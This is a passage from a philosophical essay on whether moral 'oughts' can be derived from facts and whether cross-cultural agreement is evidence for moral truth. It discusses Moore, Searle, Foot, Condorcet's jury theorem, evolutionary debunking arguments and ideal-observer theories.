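The English philosopher G. E. Moore attacked definitions like this in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Someone who knows that Fritz is an unmarried man, and still wonders whether he is a bachelor, has not understood the word. But someone could know that all human beings value revenge and still wonder whether revenge is good, without misunderstanding anything. So "good" does not mean "valued by all human beings". Moore thought the same problem would arise for any definition of "good" in terms of a natural property, roughly the kind of property that sciences study, such as being pleasant. It would always be an open question whether things with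 that property are good. He concluded that goodness is a simple property of its own that the sciences cannot study.

This open question argument is convincing against the definition, but Moore's conclusion about the property doesn't follow. For centuries, people who understood the word "water" could have wondered whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen. It was, but chemists had to discover this by experiment. Naturalists reply to Moore that goodness may be identical to some natural property in the same way, even though we couldn't learn this from the meaning of the word "good".

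Pigden accepts this reply, although he opposes naturalism. He also notes that a statement of such an identity would count as a moral claim, so a naturalist could use it as a premise without breaking Hume's law. The bridge principle would then be a discovery about what goodness is.

Based on the evidence from sixty societies, someone might propose that goodness is the property of solving problems of cooperation. On this view, people everywhere have been responding to that property without knowing what it was, much as they drank H2O before there was any chemistry. The proposal needs an account of how the word "good" came to refer to that property. The American philosopher Richard Boyd offered one in 1988, suggesting that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use, roughly the property that, over time, leads people to apply the word to things that have it.

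Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to theories like Boyd's in the early 1990s. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". If a Twin Earthling says "Water is not H2O" and an Earthling says "Water is H2O", the two are not disagreeing, because they are talking about different liquids.

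On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to praise and blame and to decide how to act, but a different property regulates their use of the words. Suppose that on Earth the property is having the best overall consequences, while on Moral Twin Earth it is conforming to certain duties. An Earthling says it is right to kill one person to save five, and a Twin says it is wrong. If moral words worked like "water", both could be speaking truly about different things. But to most people, they seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons concluded that moral words do not get their reference the way Boyd proposed.

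David Plunkett and Tim Sundell replied in 2013 that people can genuinely disagree even when they mean different things by a word. The Earthling and the Twin may disagree about what to do, or about which property the word "right" ought to stand for, given how much people's decisions depend on it. This reply is plausible and removes the objection to Boyd's account, but it also makes the account less useful. If both speakers are right about what their own words refer to and still disagree about whether to kill the one person, knowing those facts will not settle the disagreement. The same could happen on a single planet if different properties regulated the use of "right" in different cultures.

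### Searle's promise

Other philosophers have tried to derive an "ought" from particular facts, without a general theory of what "good" means. John Searle's 1964 attempt is probably the most famous. In Pigden's version of Searle's example, Smith says to Jones, "I promise to pay you $500." So Smith has promised to pay. Anyone who makes a promise takes on an obligation, so Smith has an obligation to pay, and therefore he ought to pay. Searle thought all of this followed from what promising is.

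James and Judith Thomson objected that some promises do not bind. Smith may have promised the same money to somebody else, or a relative may die without it. Searle can add the condition that other things are equal, but whether they are depends on what other obligations Smith has, which is a moral question. Pigden thinks Searle could survive the objection by retreating to the conclusion that Smith ought to pay *if* nothing cancels or outweighs the obligation, which would still be a moral conclusion.

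Pigden thinks another objection, from R. M. Hare, is more damaging. A chess player whose king is in check ought to get it out of check, but only according to the rules of chess. Similarly, the meaning of "promise" shows only that, according to the rules of promising, Smith ought to pay. William Godwin, a radical philosopher of the 1790s, understood those rules but did not think they created moral duties. In his view, if what he had promised was right, he ought to do it anyway, and if it was wrong, promising did not make it any better.

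Because this may sound like a quibble to readers who have always kept promises, Pigden compares promising with duelling, a practice that most people no longer respect. In 1829, the Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of secretly planning to undermine English liberties and bring in Catholicism. When Winchelsea refused to apologise, Wellington challenged him to a duel. The rules of duelling now required Winchelsea to fight or apologise, and anyone who denied this would have misunderstood how duelling worked. But many people at the time thought duelling barbaric, and they could deny without confusion that he had a moral duty to take part in it.

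Searle answered that people have obligations only if they have in some sense accepted them, and that Winchelsea had not. Pigden thinks this is false. Many people throughout history have believed that they owed obedience to their parents and their king without ever agreeing to it.

So the derivation needs the bridge principle that people morally ought to do what the rules of promising require. The principle is very attractive, but Godwin could reject it, and a definition of "promise" will not show that he is wrong.

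Much of the evidence for shared values has the same limitation as Searle's premises. An ethnographer who reports that a man is expected to help his brother tells us what the man ought to do according to his society's rules. If the customs of the official's town require her to hire her brother, she can know this and still wonder whether the custom is a good one.

### Foot's wolves

Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), began with how we evaluate plants and animals. An oak needs deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so there is something wrong with a wolf that eats its share of the kill but does not join the hunt. These judgments depend on how members of a species live, not on whether anyone approves.

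Foot argued that moral judgments about people have the same structure. Human beings cannot live well unless they can rely on each other, so a person who breaks promises whenever it suits him is defective in somewhat the same way as the lazy wolf. The theory of morality as cooperation seems a good source of facts for such an argument, since it describes problems that any human group has to solve.

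Foot's bridge principle is that people ought to have the qualities that human beings need to live well as the kind of creature they are. A selfish person can reject this principle. John McDowell imagined a wolf that acquires the power of reason. The wolf can see that wolves need to hunt together and still ask why it should join in when the others will catch the deer anyway. Foot would answer that being a good human specimen includes acting on good reasons, and that other people's needs are among those reasons. But the selfish person doubts that other people's needs give him a reason to act, so he is unlikely to accept this answer.

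It is also unclear what it means to live well. Foot had in mind a good human life that includes friendship and justice. If she had meant only surviving and having many descendants, her principle could endorse conquest and rape, which have given some men many descendants. However, a person who disagrees with her about justice may also disagree about which lives are good, and biology alone will not settle that disagreement.

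### Harris's science of well-being

Sam Harris, who trained as a neuroscientist, argues in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that questions about values are questions about the well-being of conscious creatures. He asks readers to imagine a world in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can. He thinks that if anything is bad, this world is, and that there are facts about how to move away from it, which science can in principle discover.

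Harris's bridge principle is that the good is whatever increases the well-being of conscious creatures. He does not claim to have proved it by experiment. He compares it to the assumption in medicine that health is worth having. No experiment proves that either, but medicine is still a science. The comparison is fair up to a point. If everybody accepted the principle, science could answer many moral questions.

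Not everybody thinks that well-being is all that matters. Some people think that murderers deserve to suffer even if this benefits nobody, or that one should keep a promise to a dead friend even if no one will ever know. They can still agree with Harris that universal misery would be terrible.

People who accept his principle may still disagree about how to apply it. Suppose that giving the post to the official's brother would help him greatly, while giving it to the stranger would help each of 10,000 residents slightly. With a perfect science of well-being, the official could measure all these effects, but she still wouldn't know whether one large benefit to a person in need outweighs thousands of small ones. She could decide that only the total matters, but that would be another moral premise, and a utilitarian would disagree about it with someone who gives priority to the worst off.

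### Means to ends people already have

Perhaps these attempts are too ambitious. "You ought to leave now if you want to catch the train" seems to follow just from facts about the train and what you want. According to one family of views, all claims about what people ought to do are claims about how to achieve what they already care about.

The bridge principle would be that people ought to take the means to their ends. As a moral principle, this is plainly false. A poisoner whose victim recovers may think he ought to have used a larger dose. He may be right that it would have worked, but he had no moral duty to use it. Even as a principle of rationality it is too simple, because the poisoner could rationally give up his plan instead. At most, it is irrational to keep an end while refusing to take the steps one knows it requires.

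A critic can therefore accept everything this view implies about means but deny that it has anything to do with morality. Moral claims seem to apply even to people who don't care about them. If we judge that a man ought not to have beaten his wife, we don't usually withdraw that judgment when we learn that he had no wish to treat her well.

Still, this seems the most promising way to use the evidence about shared values. If nearly everyone wants to live in a group whose members help one another, then facts about what keeps such groups together are relevant to nearly everyone. Nobody needs to prove that the goal is good before asking how to achieve it. The result can be very good practical advice for people who share the goal. But the official has two goals, and she could know the best means to each and still not know which to pursue if she can't achieve both.

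### What facts can do without a bridge principle

Facts often change people's moral opinions by showing that their other beliefs are false. Suppose villagers want to kill a woman because they think she made a child ill by witchcraft. If they become convinced that the illness came from a polluted well, they lose their reason, by their own standards, for killing her. An outsider does not have to persuade them that murder is wrong or that children matter, because they already believe both. The villagers may still find another reason to hate her, which more facts might not remove.

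Facts also determine which options people have. If the stranger has already moved abroad, the official cannot hire him, and on the usual view it makes no sense to say that she ought to. This relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which some have rejected. Pigden cites Martin Luther, who held that God necessarily foreknows everything people do. It seems to follow that sinners could not have acted otherwise, even though they ought to have. Someone who agrees with Luther could accept that an action is impossible and still hold that there is a duty to do it.

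More often, facts show that there are more options than people thought. Suppose the official learns that the next town urgently needs a clerk and that her brother would be happy to work there. She can then hire the stranger and also help her brother, without having to work out which mattered more.

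## Whether agreement is evidence that a value is correct

Universal agreement on a value does not entail that the value is correct, but evidence rarely entails anything. If five strangers tell the police that a red van left the scene of a robbery, there may still have been no red van. The police should look for one anyway, because the easiest way to explain why five people describe the same vehicle is that they saw it. Someone could defend a shared value in the same way:

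1. People in nearly all cultures judge that helping one's family is good.
2. The best explanation of their agreement is that they have all recognised a moral truth.
3. So helping one's family is probably good.

Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Agreement supports a claim only to the extent that people would have been less likely to agree if the claim had been false. If the police learned that all five witnesses had heard about the red van from the same man in a bar, they would lose interest in the van, because the witnesses would have said "red van" whether or not there was one.

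### When many judges are better than one

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than the individuals in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains his result, which concerns a choice between two options, one correct. Every judge must have the same probability of being right, greater than one half. The judges must also be independent, so that one judge being right does not change the probability that the others are. If both conditions hold, the majority of an odd number of judges becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty.

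Suppose each judge is right 60 percent of the time. With three judges, the chance that all are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 judges, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

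If a hundred of the judges copy the remaining one, the group has only one opinion, and it is right 60 percent of the time. Even occasional copying makes the group much less reliable. Suppose each of the hundred copies a leader 30 percent of the time and otherwise thinks for himself. When the leader is wrong, each of the others is right only if he doesn't copy her and gets the answer right himself, which happens 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of the time. That is less than half, so the majority is nearly always wrong when she is. Overall, the majority is right about 62 percent of the time.

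Judges who never communicate may still not be independent, because the same thing can influence all of them. If a witness lies convincingly, the whole jury is likely to get the verdict wrong, even with a secret ballot. The encyclopedia describes a later version of the theorem that accounts for these common causes. If the shared evidence supports the correct answer in three cases out of four and misleads in the fourth, no group, however large, can expect its majority to be right more than 75 percent of the time.

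A common cause can produce agreement, as in an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most people preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another group was offered the same programmes, described by how many would die, and most preferred the gamble to 400 certain deaths. The two majorities disagreed about the same choice, so the wording must have produced at least some of the agreement within each group.

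In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. An error theorist would reject this assumption for moral questions, and the mathematics gives her no reason to accept it. The assumption does not require full-blown realism, though. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that moral facts as constructivists understand them would be enough, provided they are settled before anyone votes.

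We also cannot easily tell whether people are right about moral questions more than half the time. We can test a doctor's diagnoses against autopsies, but to test people's moral judgments we would need correct answers, which we would have to rely on moral judgments to get.

### One species, many societies

Human cultures clearly do not form their moral values independently, so agreement among 101 of them amounts to fewer than 101 independent judgments. Traders, conquerors and missionaries carry moral rules from one society to another. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing societies that are far apart, but the people in all of them inherited much of their psychology from the same ancestors. According to Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, recent work on the evolution of morality suggests that natural selection favoured the human moral sense chiefly because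 it promoted cooperation within small tribes.

The societies also agree more than independent judges of modest ability would. Ethnographers recorded approval of respect for property in 54 of the sixty societies that Curry and his colleagues studied. If this approval is correct, and each society independently had a 60 percent chance of getting it right, the chance that all 54 would do so is about one in a trillion. So either people are extremely good at recognising this value, or something has influenced all of them, or both.

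Agreement can be good evidence even when it has a common cause. People everywhere agree that fire burns, partly because they inherited similar skin and nerves, and nobody thinks this makes their agreement worthless. Whether moral agreement is also good evidence depends on whether natural selection made us better at detecting moral facts that exist independently of our judgments, as it made us better at detecting heat.

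### Street's dilemma for realists

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that it did not. Her target is the realist's claim that some truths about value are independent of our attitudes. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value or that it has some relation.
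3. If it has none, most of our judgments about value are probably mistaken.
4. If it has some, the relation must be that our ancestors survived and reproduced better because they could grasp those truths.
5. Science has a better explanation of our values, which does not mention such truths.
6. So realists must accept either that we are mostly mistaken about value or that bad science is true.

For step 1, Street compares what people value with what they could have valued. People nearly everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone's kindness is a reason to be kind in return. They could instead have thought that kindness is a reason to harm the person who showed it, but creatures who thought so would have left few descendants. Street claims that people inherit basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than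 moral opinions themselves. Chimpanzees may share these tendencies, which influence the moral opinions people later form. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill other men's children, and the moral views we reach after reflection would probably be very different.

Step 3 would follow because natural selection would have pushed our values in directions unrelated to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist may reply that people can correct their values by thinking. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she points out that we can test a value only against our other values and the facts. If most of our values were wrong to begin with, we would be using mostly mistaken values to correct the others.

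Step 4 leads to what Street calls the tracking account, on which our ancestors benefited from seeing what was truly valuable. Failing to notice a predator could get them eaten, but it is much less obvious how failing to notice an independent moral truth could have hurt them. Street's own explanation, the adaptive link account, is simpler. Parents who felt they should care for their children did so, and more of their children survived.

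The simpler explanation also covers tendencies that many people now reject, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders. This favouritism may have directed our ancestors' help towards relatives and people likely to return it. Few realists would explain it by saying that outsiders really do matter less.

### Joyce and the paranoid patient

Richard Joyce draws a more sceptical conclusion from a similar story. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout from a Harvard course on metaethics, reconstructs his argument along these lines:

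1. Human beings evolved to make moral judgments because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce.
2. It would have helped their ancestors just as well if the judgments had been untrue.
3. So human beings would have made those judgments even if they had been untrue.
4. So they make them irrespective of whether they are true.
5. So their moral judgments are unjustified.

Without step 2 the argument would fail, because usefulness alone does not make a belief suspect. Evolution presumably gave people their basic grasp of arithmetic too, but arithmetic is useful because it is true. If three lions enter a cave and two leave, anyone who thinks the cave is empty is in danger.

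Joyce supports the move to step 5 with the case of John, who is so paranoid about Sally that he would think she was out to get him whatever she did. Once we know this, his belief gives us no reason to think that Sally means him harm, though she still may. To conclude that moral judgments are probably *false*, Joyce needs independent grounds for thinking that moral demands are unlikely to exist. The handout objects that such grounds would support his conclusion without any appeal to evolution.

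If Joyce is right about step 3, premise 2 of the argument from agreement is very hard to defend. People would have agreed that helping family is good even if it were not, so their agreement is not evidence that it is.

### Third factors

Joyce's second premise would be false if whatever makes an action useful to our genes also makes it right. Feeding a hungry child helps a parent's genes because it keeps the child alive, and plausibly parents ought to feed their children for the same reason. If so, the belief that parents should feed their children could have been useful only if it was true.

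In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) develops a reply of this kind for realists. He accepts that realists have to explain how our beliefs could match moral truths that do not cause anything. He starts from the premise that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection favoured beliefs that led our ancestors to act in ways that promoted survival, so it favoured beliefs that recommend something good. Nobody had to detect any moral truths for this to happen. Survival is a third factor, connected both to what we believe and to what is good.

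Erik Wielenberg uses a different third factor, our mental capacities, to explain how we know that we have rights. He thinks the capacities a creature needs to believe that it has rights are enough to give it rights. The capacities therefore explain both why we can have the belief and why it is true.

Critics object that each reply assumes a moral claim of the kind the debunkers question. It is no surprise that creatures like us think survival is good. Street's lion-like people could likewise start from the premise that killing a rival's young is good, notice that natural selection led them to approve of it, and conclude that their moral beliefs were reliable.

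Enoch can answer that the lion-like people would be starting from a false premise, and that everyone has to start from some premise, just as we cannot check our eyesight without eventually using our eyes. This seems a fair defence of someone who already believes in independent moral truths and wants to know whether evolution forces her to give up that belief. It supports the argument from agreement much less. Someone who doubts that survival is good gets no evidence that it is from hearing that all humans believe it, because natural selection would have led them to believe it whether or not it was true.

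### Whether the debunkers prove too much

Another common reply is that Street's reasoning would undermine more than moral realism. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from another Harvard course, describes the objection. If natural selection shaped our judgments about what we have reason to do, it also shaped our judgments about what we have reason to believe. The dilemma would then show that reasons for belief depend on our attitudes as well. Many philosophers find this absurd, because fossils seem to be evidence for evolution whether or not anyone is inclined to treat them as evidence.

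Street says in a note that she thinks her argument extends to reasons for belief. This is consistent, but it makes the argument harder to accept. A reader who is more confident that fossils are evidence than that every step of the dilemma is sound could reasonably conclude that the argument contains a mistake.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether the evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on are plausible. Street admits that they are speculative, but she thinks any good causal explanation of our values would create the same problem, provided it explained enough of them without mentioning independent moral truths. If people value property because of their upbringing rather than their genes, a realist still has to explain how upbringing is connected to moral truth. Doubts about the biology therefore damage Joyce's argument more than Street's.

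Philosophers have not settled the matter. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, Mogensen (2014) thinks that the usual debunking arguments fail, all of which rely on the claim that nature did not select for true moral beliefs, but that a different kind could succeed. *Reason monolithism (2023)* defends a new version of the dilemma against T. M. Scanlon's form of realism, which does not need natural selection to have tracked moral truths.

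### What agreement means to a constructivist

Street rejects realism to avoid the conclusion that we are mostly wrong about value, which she finds far-fetched. On the constructivist view she sketches, a judgment about a person's reasons is true if it would survive scrutiny in light of all that person's other values. On this view, truths about value depend on the values we start from, and evolution supplied many of those, so it is not surprising that our evolved values overlap with the truths.

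Constructivists can still say that people make moral mistakes. In their view, a man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up that belief after comparing it with everything else he values. But if he would keep it, there is no further standard by which he is wrong.

On this view, other people's agreement about a value is evidence about a person's own values only because she probably resembles them. Suppose the official from the hiring case wonders whether her brother's need gives her a reason to help him. Nearly everyone values family, so she probably does too, and the value would probably survive her own scrutiny. But if she found after careful thought that family meant nothing to her, and that nothing else she valued required her to care about it, everyone else's agreement would not show that she was mistaken.

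### From disagreement to scepticism

If agreement is evidence for moral truths, disagreement may be evidence against them. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, an error theorist, argued in 1977 that it is. He attributed scientific disagreements to speculation on inadequate evidence, but thought that moral disagreements reflect how people live. For example, he thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

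Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, sets out an argument of this kind:

1. People disagree deeply and widely about morality.
2. The best explanation is that their moral opinions reflect their cultures and ways of life, not an independent moral reality.
3. So their moral opinions do not reflect an independent moral reality.

This is the reverse of the argument from agreement, and it depends just as heavily on its second premise. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that our opinions do not reflect moral truths, so Mackie would need a further argument to show that no moral truths exist.

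Realists have other explanations of the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that some people disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects, and that self-interest makes people resist moral views that condemn what they want to do. Nobody's way of life depends on how many moons Jupiter has, so we might expect astronomers to agree about that more easily than slave-owners and abolitionists would agree about slavery.

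These explanations seem right for many disputes, but they may not account for all of them. Some people may agree about all the effects of the death penalty and still disagree about whether murderers deserve to die. It is difficult to say how much disagreement would remain among people who knew all the facts.

Disagreement also counts only against the claims that people disagree about. Mackie's argument has little force against the claim that helping family is good, which hardly anyone denies, but more against a claim about whether family or the group comes first.

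However, even when people all agree on a value, their agreement is not by itself evidence that the value is correct. Given Hamilton's rule, we would expect creatures like us to value helping relatives, whether or not there is any independent truth about whether we should.

### The old consensus on slavery

Many societies have accepted slavery, including those of ancient Greece and Rome. Enoch points out that the Greeks could have been wrong to think slavery permissible, so our disagreement with them does not show, as some people claim it does, that there is no objective truth about it. But if the Greeks were wrong, a Greek who treated agreement as evidence would have reached the wrong conclusion.

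Condorcet's conditions help explain how this could happen. Free citizens profited from slave labour, so they were probably more likely than not to misjudge whether it was wrong, and asking more of them would have made a mistaken majority more likely. They also grew up with the same laws and customs, so their judgments were not fully independent. A survey of citizens would have left out the slaves, who had the best reason to notice what was wrong with slavery. The agreement was also incomplete. Aristotle, who defended slavery, reported that some of his contemporaries thought it contrary to nature and unjust.

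False factual beliefs explain part of the old consensus on slavery. Aristotle thought that some people are slaves by nature because they cannot govern their own lives by reason. He was wrong, and anyone who accepted slavery only for that reason would have had to change their mind on learning so. But others accepted slavery without holding that belief. The Roman jurist Florentinus defined it as an institution that subjects one person to another's ownership contrary to nature, and Roman law kept it anyway. Better knowledge of human abilities would not have been enough to change the mind of someone like him.

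A realist can say that Florentinus was mistaken to accept slavery, whatever else he valued. A constructivist like Street can say so only if Florentinus would have rejected slavery after scrutinising it in light of his other values. Perhaps he would have, since he already recognised that something about slavery was unnatural. But constructivism of this kind implies that a slave-owner with sufficiently harsh and consistent values would have made no mistake, and many people will count that as a reason to reject it.

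People did not come to today's near-universal condemnation of slavery independently either. In the nineteenth century, Britain used treaties and its navy to make other countries give up the slave trade, and newer states copied much of their law from older ones. Still, this agreement is better evidence than the old agreement that slavery was acceptable. It includes descendants of both slaves and slave owners, and many people came to it against their own financial interests. It is also harder to explain as a product of natural selection, which would more readily have led people to approve of enslaving outsiders.

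## Whether better-informed people would come to agree

Hume appealed to a well-informed and impartial spectator, and many later philosophers have similarly grounded values in what people would judge or want under better conditions. This approach, called idealisation, replaces people's actual judgments with those they would make if they were informed, consistent and reflective.

Without some idealisation, it is hard to see how anyone could be mistaken about their own values. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) points out that if an act were wrong for you whenever you disapproved of it, you could never make such a mistake, and there would be no point in thinking your values over.

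Idealisation might also help settle conflicts. People who rank family and group differently might agree once they knew more, and their improved ranking could provide the hierarchy that the list of shared values lacks. Whether this works depends on what a theory improves about people, what it leaves unchanged, and whether it requires them all to end up agreeing.

### Ideal observers and informed selves

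In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The philosopher Jason Kawall considers this perhaps the best-known explicit defence of an ideal observer theory. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them at once, is not influenced by personal interests or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would make the definition circular.

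Firth's definition refers to "any" ideal observer, so if one would approve of hiring the official's brother and another would not, hiring him is neither right nor wrong. The definition makes moral claims true only where ideal observers agree, but it does not show that they would agree. It also explains how two townspeople can contradict each other about the post, since both are making claims about the same observers and cannot both be right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory partly on this ground.

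Peter Railton (1986) started with what is good for an individual. For Railton, a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of him would want his actual self to want. This version keeps his temperament, body and circumstances. In one of Railton's examples, a traveller feels ill and wants milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated. If he knew everything about his condition, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) explains that Railton wants to avoid a theory on which something could be good for a person but have no appeal to him even when he understood it.

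This theory does not require people to agree, because different things can be good for different travellers. In his account of what is morally right, Railton adds the condition that everyone's interests count equally. That makes agreement much more likely, but only because he has told the informed judges how to weigh people's interests against each other.

In 1989, David Lewis proposed an account that idealises people less. He thought that to value something is to want to want it, as a smoker may value being free of the desire to smoke. He held that something is a value if we would value it after imagining it as fully and accurately as possible. As Sobel notes, this does not require knowing every truth. Lewis left open how far different people would be disposed to value the same things.

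### Smith's fully rational people

Michael Smith's theory depends on convergence more than any of theirs. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he says that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has made her desires as coherent and unified as she can. Smith thinks that making desires coherent in this way can create new basic desires and destroy old ones. For example, someone who wants to help a neighbour, a colleague and a stranger on the train may acquire a general desire to help people if it makes better sense of the whole set.

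Smith also thinks that a reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances. So when we talk about reasons, he thinks, we presuppose that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in those circumstances. He predicts that they would, because moral argument has produced agreement before, for example about slavery. He suspects that stubborn disagreements often persist because people defer to an authority, such as a religious one, instead of reasoning freely. He accepts that if fully rational people would not agree, there are no such reasons and the error theorists are right.

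The historical evidence for his prediction is mixed. Argument changed many people's minds about slavery, but so did coercion by the British navy. People who agree that slavery is wrong may still disagree about other moral questions, such as how much they owe their brothers.

### Reflective equilibrium

The theories above describe hypothetical people, but John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes a procedure that actual people can follow, at least roughly. They start with their considered judgments, which are those they make calmly and confidently with nothing to gain. They then look for principles that would explain those judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less credible, and they continue until their principles and judgments agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

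Suppose the official is sure that public posts should go to the most able applicant, but also that a wounded veteran may be given some preference. She can add an exception to her principle or give up her view about veterans. If she adds the exception, she has to ask why need should count for a veteran and not for her brother. All her judgments are open to revision, and only the set she started with is fixed.

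Rawls took for granted that people's equilibria would either be about the same or divide along a few main lines, like those between the traditional moral theories. By *Political Liberalism* (1993), he had come to expect reasonable people in a free society to go on disagreeing about their deepest values, partly because people with different experiences weigh the same considerations differently. He looked for agreement on basic political principles instead.

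### Two advisers and one vacancy

Suppose the official asks two friends for advice. Marta starts out family-first and counts a benefit to a close relative three times as heavily as an equal benefit to the town. Anton starts out group-first and counts it half as heavily. Write *b* for how much the post would benefit the brother and *t* for how much more the stranger would benefit the town. Marta favours the brother when 3*b* > *t*, and Anton favours him when *b*/2 > *t*. (This assumes that the two benefits have a common scale.)

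At first they also disagree about the facts. Marta doubts that the stranger is much better, and Anton thinks the brother will soon find other work. After looking at the same evidence, they agree that *b* is 4 and *t* is 6. Marta compares 12 with 6 and chooses the brother, while Anton compares 2 with 6 and chooses the stranger. They would have given the same advice if *t* had been above 12 or below 2, but for any value in between, they would disagree even if they knew the stakes perfectly.

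Next they remove their inconsistencies. Marta remembers a very similar case, in which she denounced the mayor of the next town for hiring his nephew. Anton remembers talking a nurse into seeing his daughter first, and feeling no guilt about it. Marta can change her mind about the brother or decide she was unfair to the mayor. Anton can decide that he wronged the other patients, or that family counts for more than he thought. Each has to give something up to become more consistent, but either change would work. If Marta excuses the mayor and Anton condemns himself, they will both be more consistent but will disagree as much as before.

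They will end up with the same ranking only if something else is also true, perhaps that their weights depend on factual beliefs. If Marta puts family first only because she thinks nobody else will feed people without work, and Anton puts the group first only because he thinks favouritism always ends in corruption, both may care most about preventing hardship. Evidence about poor relief and family-run offices could then change both weights, and could lead Marta and Anton to the same ranking if they also agreed on how to compare different kinds of hardship.

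Or perhaps people are alike enough that they would agree if they could fully imagine one another's lives. If Marta could picture every resident's life as vividly as her brother's, she might stop favouring him. Anton might likewise come to feel what it is like to have a brother turn you away. That they would end up agreeing is a psychological prediction that nobody can fully test.

If the other explanations fail, Smith's remaining option is to argue that reason itself rules out one of the weights. He would have to show that Marta reasons badly when she gives a brother triple weight, even though she knows everything relevant and does not contradict herself.

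### Whether one mind could survey every life

An informed adviser has to know what different lives would be like, and philosophers have doubted that one person could. Sobel mentions his 1994 argument that someone who wants to compare all the first kisses she might have had cannot try them one after another, because after several she is no longer a person who has never kissed anyone. Connie Rosati, David Velleman and Don Loeb raised related doubts about full-information theories.

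Rosati's 1995 version is particularly troubling for Marta and Anton. What a person can appreciate depends on her character as well as her information. A man who feels no family loyalty cannot learn what it is like while he remains indifferent, and if he comes to feel it, he is no longer judging as the man he was. An adviser who could appreciate both lives might need traits that no single person can combine.

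One reply is that the adviser could forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. She would have a genuine first kiss each time, but she would still have to compare the remembered lives from some point of view, and someone with a different character might compare them differently.

Sobel also objected that the adviser, as a perfected self, might see the original's limited life much as we would see severe brain damage, and conclude that the original would be better off dead. A commenter on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the original could have acquired with enough time and resources. This would make the adviser easier to recognise, but she would also have less information, and so less claim to judge every life fairly.

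Despite all this, Sobel still regards informed-desire theories as the most plausible accounts of well-being, although he admits serious objections remain. His position is reasonable if the aim is to choose between a few lives that one person could actually lead, but the case for a single judge of everybody's lives is much weaker.

### Why idealise at all

Enoch asked in 2005 what entitles these theorists to appeal to idealised desires rather than actual ones. It makes sense to fix a watch before reading it, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Likewise, if our desires make things good, there seems to be no reason to improve them before consulting them. Enoch suspects that idealisers add conditions because actual desires give answers that idealisers already believe are wrong. If so, they are relying on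 a standard that their theory was meant to replace.

Sobel replies that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, not a desire for the actual thing. Someone who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, without knowing that they would be miserable together, wants a marriage she could not actually have. Information lets her desire respond to the real option. He compares this to an ice cream tasting, where the organisers can have people clean their palates between flavours without knowing in advance which flavour anyone ought to prefer.

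Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had already conceded that his argument does not count against theorists who openly revise the ordinary idea of value, as Lewis and Railton did.

Sobel's reply seems right about information, but it does not justify everything that idealisers add. Knowing more about the stranger helps the official to want or reject the options as they really are, but counting his interests equally with her brother's does not make her beliefs about either man more accurate. Firth's disinterested observer and Railton's equal counting of interests therefore need some other defence, and much of the agreement depends on these conditions.

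### The order in which people meet reasons

Marta holds three beliefs that cannot all be true. She thinks that the mayor was wrong to hire his nephew, that the official would be right to hire her brother, and that the two cases do not differ in any way that matters. Any two of these beliefs can be true together.

If Marta first reads about families who lost their pensions because of the nephew's mistakes, she may give up her view about the brother. If she first spends a week with the brother's hungry children, she may forgive the mayor. She will interpret whatever she learns next in light of the view she kept, so she could reach a reflective equilibrium with a different ranking depending on the order in which she learned the same facts.

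Firth can avoid this problem because his observer takes in everything at once, although nobody knows how such a mind would reach a verdict. Others could count only the conclusions that a person would reach whatever order they took in the information. This test is fair but might give the official no answer in the cases where she most wanted one.

### The coherent Caligula

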